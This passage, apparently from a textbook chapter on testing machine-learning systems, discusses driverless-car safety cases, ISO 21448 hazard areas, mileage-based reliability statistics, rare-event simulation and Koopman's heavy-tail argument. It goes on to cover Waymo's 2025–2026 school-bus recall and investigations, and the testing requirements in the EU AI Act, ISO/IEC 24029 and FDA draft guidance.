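Developers of driverless cars use all three kinds of test, and no single test can justify removing the human driver. They combine the results in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Narrower claims support the main claim, and each narrower claim is supported by evidence. For example, simulated encounters, trials in a car park and road records might support the claim that a car behaves safely around school buses. If new evidence contradicts any of these results, a reviewer can see which claims lose support.

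### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a model may misinterpret an image from a working camera. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, two of them hazardous, and developers have to shrink those two until the remaining risk is acceptable.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
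|---|---|---|
| Known | Light rain on an empty, straight road | Cloudburst on a tight bend, with a car braking ahead |
| Unknown | An oddity nobody listed, which the car handles | A combination nobody thought of, which makes the car fail |

Most of the tests described so far apply to the known hazardous area. Experts build rare cases by combining conditions. For example, *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* combines rain of at least 20 mm an hour, a bend with a radius of 100 metres or less, a speed of at least 100 km/h and hard braking by the third vehicle ahead. A boundary test then varies the rain or the speed to find the values at which the car can no longer drive safely.

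In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, describes two situations that form a natural pair for a counterfactual test. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round.

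Unknown hazardous scenarios are hard to test for because nobody can write a test for a scenario they haven't imagined. In an ordinary car, the driver deals with whatever the designers overlooked, as *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) points out, but a driverless car has no driver to do this. According to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), developers can't anticipate every rare case, yet ISO 21448 requires them to determine how much these cases add to the remaining risk.

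*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) suggests several ways to look for unknown cases, including rare-event simulation, searches near the model's decision boundary, and running two different autopilots in one vehicle to see when they disagree. But a boundary search misses errors the model makes with high confidence, and two autopilots can make the same mistake. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019) points out that even with a highly accurate simulator, testers still have to decide which scenarios to run.

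### How many miles would be enough?

Driving on real roads does sample unknown scenarios, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. The trouble is the distance required. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, worked it out for US roads, where human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They used the zero-failure bound from the previous section, with each mile as one test:

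n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

C is the desired confidence level, R is the probability of driving a mile without a death, and n is the number of miles the cars must drive without a death to demonstrate that reliability. With C = 0.95 and R = 1 − 0.0000000109, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

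That is the smallest of their answers for deaths, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Other questions need far more driving:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
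| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Larger improvements take fewer miles to detect. By the same formula, showing that a car had halved the human rates would take about 1.1 billion miles for deaths but only about 16 million for injuries.

Some of these distances now look achievable, though all of them looked out of reach in 2016. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) noted in October 2025 that cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had passed 100 million miles that July and were adding about two million a week. At that pace, the total would reach 275 million miles in early 2027.

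But the total would not settle the question, because the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way it is used changes. Lorenzo Strigini makes this point in a mailing-list exchange quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo updates its software and enters new cities, so its miles come from many different systems. Counting only the current version's miles would sharply reduce the total, while counting all of them assumes that no update made the car worse. The human death rate used as the benchmark also changes. Kalra and Paddock note that it had been 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

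### Substitutes for road miles

Most miles driven are uneventful, so one approach is to simulate mainly the dangerous moments. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues tested a complete driving system in simulated motorway traffic, using importance sampling to make accidents more common (*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, 2018). This method was 2 to 20 times as efficient as plain sampling.

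*Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation in which the surrounding cars drive like the people in recorded traffic until a manoeuvre such as cutting in could cause a crash. A trained program then makes that manoeuvre more likely, and importance weights correct the crash rate for this afterwards. The team trained the program only on critical moments because uneventful ones would have swamped its training. They also drove a real car on test tracks and fed it virtual traffic. Their tests estimated the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. A speed-up of that size would reduce 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000.

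However, the estimate describes the simulated traffic, because the weights correct for how often the simulator produces a manoeuvre and not for how often real drivers make it. If the simulator never produces a child stepping out from behind a bus, that event has a probability of zero in the estimate, no matter how many miles the tester simulates.

A second response is to collect rare events from real driving. *WOD-E2E* (2025), from Waymo's researchers, presents a public set of 4,021 recorded segments, about 12 hours in total, showing situations that occur in less than 0.03% of daily driving. A model receives the camera images and predicts the car's path over the next few seconds, and it is scored on how well that path matches those human raters preferred. Because the images are real, the result doesn't depend on a simulator's graphics or traffic. But the recording doesn't change in response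 to the model's output, so the test can't show a small steering error growing into a large one or other drivers reacting to it. Like ImageNet-A, the collection can't be used to estimate how often a model would fail in use.

The third response applies a counterfactual to a whole crash. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*, Scanlon and colleagues (2021), also at Waymo, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then simulated each crash with Waymo's software in place of one of the human drivers. In the 52 simulations where the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, no collision occurred. In the 39 where it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the collisions and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from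 behind.

Even taken at face value, 52 successes out of 52 are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5.6% in crashes of this kind. The simulator also has to fill in details missing from the records, such as exact speeds and what the other person would have done if the first car had behaved differently. Finally, driving software will avoid most crashes caused by drink or distraction, but it may make mistakes that no human driver would, and old crash records contain none of those.

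### Why fixing one case at a time may not be enough

Developers also use road miles to find faults, which they then fix. Koopman argues that progress can stall with this approach. In an example from Koopman (2018), a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the developer drives a billion test miles and fixes every problem that appears. Whether progress stalls depends on how many different kinds of surprise there are.

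| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion test miles | Probably all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises, before fixes | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles between surprises, after fixes | Very many | 1.01 million |

In the right-hand column, a thousand successful repairs make the car only 1% better. Statisticians call such a distribution *heavy-tailed*, meaning that individually very rare events add up to a large share of the total.

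The example shows only that progress could stall. Nobody knows the real distribution of surprises, and Koopman's slides have a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". A developer could get some idea of it from how many surprises repeat. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, most of the 1,000 in the test would repeat earlier ones, whereas with 100,000 kinds only about five would. Someone would have to decide when two surprises are of the same kind, which is not always obvious.

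The example also assumes that each repair fixes only the case that prompted it. If every repair also fixed nine related kinds of case, the gap between surprises would grow to about 1.11 million miles, which is better but still modest. Koopman accepts in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalising from observed cases to whole classes will help. But in his more recent essay on edge cases, he warns that retraining may not fix even the case it was meant for.

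Koopman's remedy is for the car to detect situations it can't handle and get help, usually from a remote human operator. He says this requires the car to request help when it needs it, and the helper to have a good picture of the scene, enough time and control to act, and the right answer. The car's part is difficult because models can assign very high confidence to their outputs on unfamiliar inputs, as one driving model did with Indian street scenes.

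### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Every developer knows this rule, so the scenario was a known one. Waymo's cars still broke the rule repeatedly in the autumn of 2025.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a bus sometimes drove on because the system classified it as blocking the bus. Only the combination of the older feature and the new predictions caused this behaviour.

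An invariance test across software versions would have been useful here. It would have presented the old and new releases with the same stopped bus and checked that both waited. The test would have had to run long enough for the software to classify the car as being in the way. Waymo's report does not describe what testing the August release went through.

Waymo found the fault by monitoring its cars on the road, after its tests had missed it. The first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then passed a school bus. Engineers noticed the rising rate of such events and identified the cause in October. They validated a fix and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. By then Waymo knew of 12 citations but no collisions. The company believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios'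 *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more violations after Waymo announced the update on 5 November, though some may have involved cars that had not yet received it. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a car park, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour test. The district's transport director told School Transportation News, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the total was 24.

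At least one later incident had a different cause. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The car had detected that it needed help, as Koopman asks, but the assistant gave the wrong answer. Testing the driving model alone could not have revealed this failure, because it arose from the combination of model and assistant.

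There may be other causes too. Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the cars never visibly slowed, which doesn't fit the recall report's explanation. He suspects a switch to end-to-end learning, where one network handles everything from camera to steering, but he presents this as speculation.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents that NHTSA had identified came after the fix was complete, according to the Reuters story in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This is strong evidence that the problem continued after the fix, but the fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and the period since has been much longer. If there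 were 20 incidents a month for two months before the fix and five a month for ten months after it, most incidents would come after the fix even though the rate had fallen by three quarters. Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

### Crash averages and particular failures

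Waymo defends itself by citing its overall record. A spokesperson told The Independent that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. In 2025, Waymo researchers reported a similar reduction, 92% over 56.7 million miles. Both figures come from Waymo, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance or to small flaws in the human benchmark. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, which led NHTSA to open another investigation, but a single crash does little to change the overall difference.

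Waymo's record on school buses barely affects that average, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to a crash rate. Similarly, 40 refused pensioners hardly lower a loan model's accuracy. Koopman therefore argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in every specific situation, not just on average. He thinks Waymo should have stopped operating near loading school buses until it had solved the problem.

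Koopman also argues that Waymo is worse than people at this task. He divides 24 violations by a fleet of about 200 cars in Austin to get 12%, and puts the figure for human drivers at roughly 1%. The comparison is weak, since a robotaxi is on the road for much more of the day than a private car and so meets more buses. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Human drivers break the rule too. In the January incident, six vehicles passed the bus, and only one was a Waymo.

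The disagreement is mostly about what "safe enough" means. If it means fewer injuries overall, Waymo has a good case, and pausing the service could lead to more deaths by putting people back in ordinary cars. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that definitions built around human-supervised vehicles need revisiting. In a related paper, they require lower overall risk but also, among other things, that the computer not drive negligently or shift risk onto vulnerable groups. Under those requirements, a low overall injury rate would not make up for driving past children who are boarding a bus.

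Both sides can accept that testing doesn't end at release. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that Koopman and Widen discuss, calls for developers to track *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether the claims in a safety case still hold. One example would be the number of stop arms passed per thousand encounters. Waymo did something similar when its monitoring detected the rise in September.

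### What the general rules require

Lawmakers and standards bodies have mostly avoided setting a pass mark. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) explained that US federal vehicle safety standards did not address automated driving at the time, so a car could meet all of them and still drive straight into a wall.

The EU's AI Act covers a much wider range of systems. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to cope as well as possible with errors and inconsistencies. Developers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions. The article mentions adversarial examples, so it is relevant to testing near the decision boundary, but it does not require edge-case sets or counterfactual pairs. Article 9 requires developers to test against thresholds that they choose themselves in advance.

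A model that decides on loans to individuals is high-risk under the Act, so the bank in the earlier examples would have to justify its own threshold. A 99% accuracy score would not automatically be enough. Driverless cars fall under separate EU rules on vehicle approval, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as lending. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

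The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessing it. The second, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. These documents help a tester choose and carry out a method, but they don't specify how large a range of inputs a proof must cover or what share of inputs must pass.

The US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical device software in January 2025. It recommends testing on data that represent the intended patients and reporting results by subgroup. Such a breakdown could have exposed the collapsed-lung model's poor results on untreated patients. The draft sets no general pass mark either.

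Poretschkin and colleagues note that the right quality criteria depend heavily on where a system is used, so their assessment catalogue has the developer analyse the risks first and then set criteria to match. The catalogue assesses robustness separately from reliability in standard cases, so that a good score on ordinary inputs doesn't obscure a poor one on difficult inputs. Because developers set their own criteria, two of them can test the same kind of product against different thresholds, and an assessor has to judge the reasons for each threshold as well as the result.
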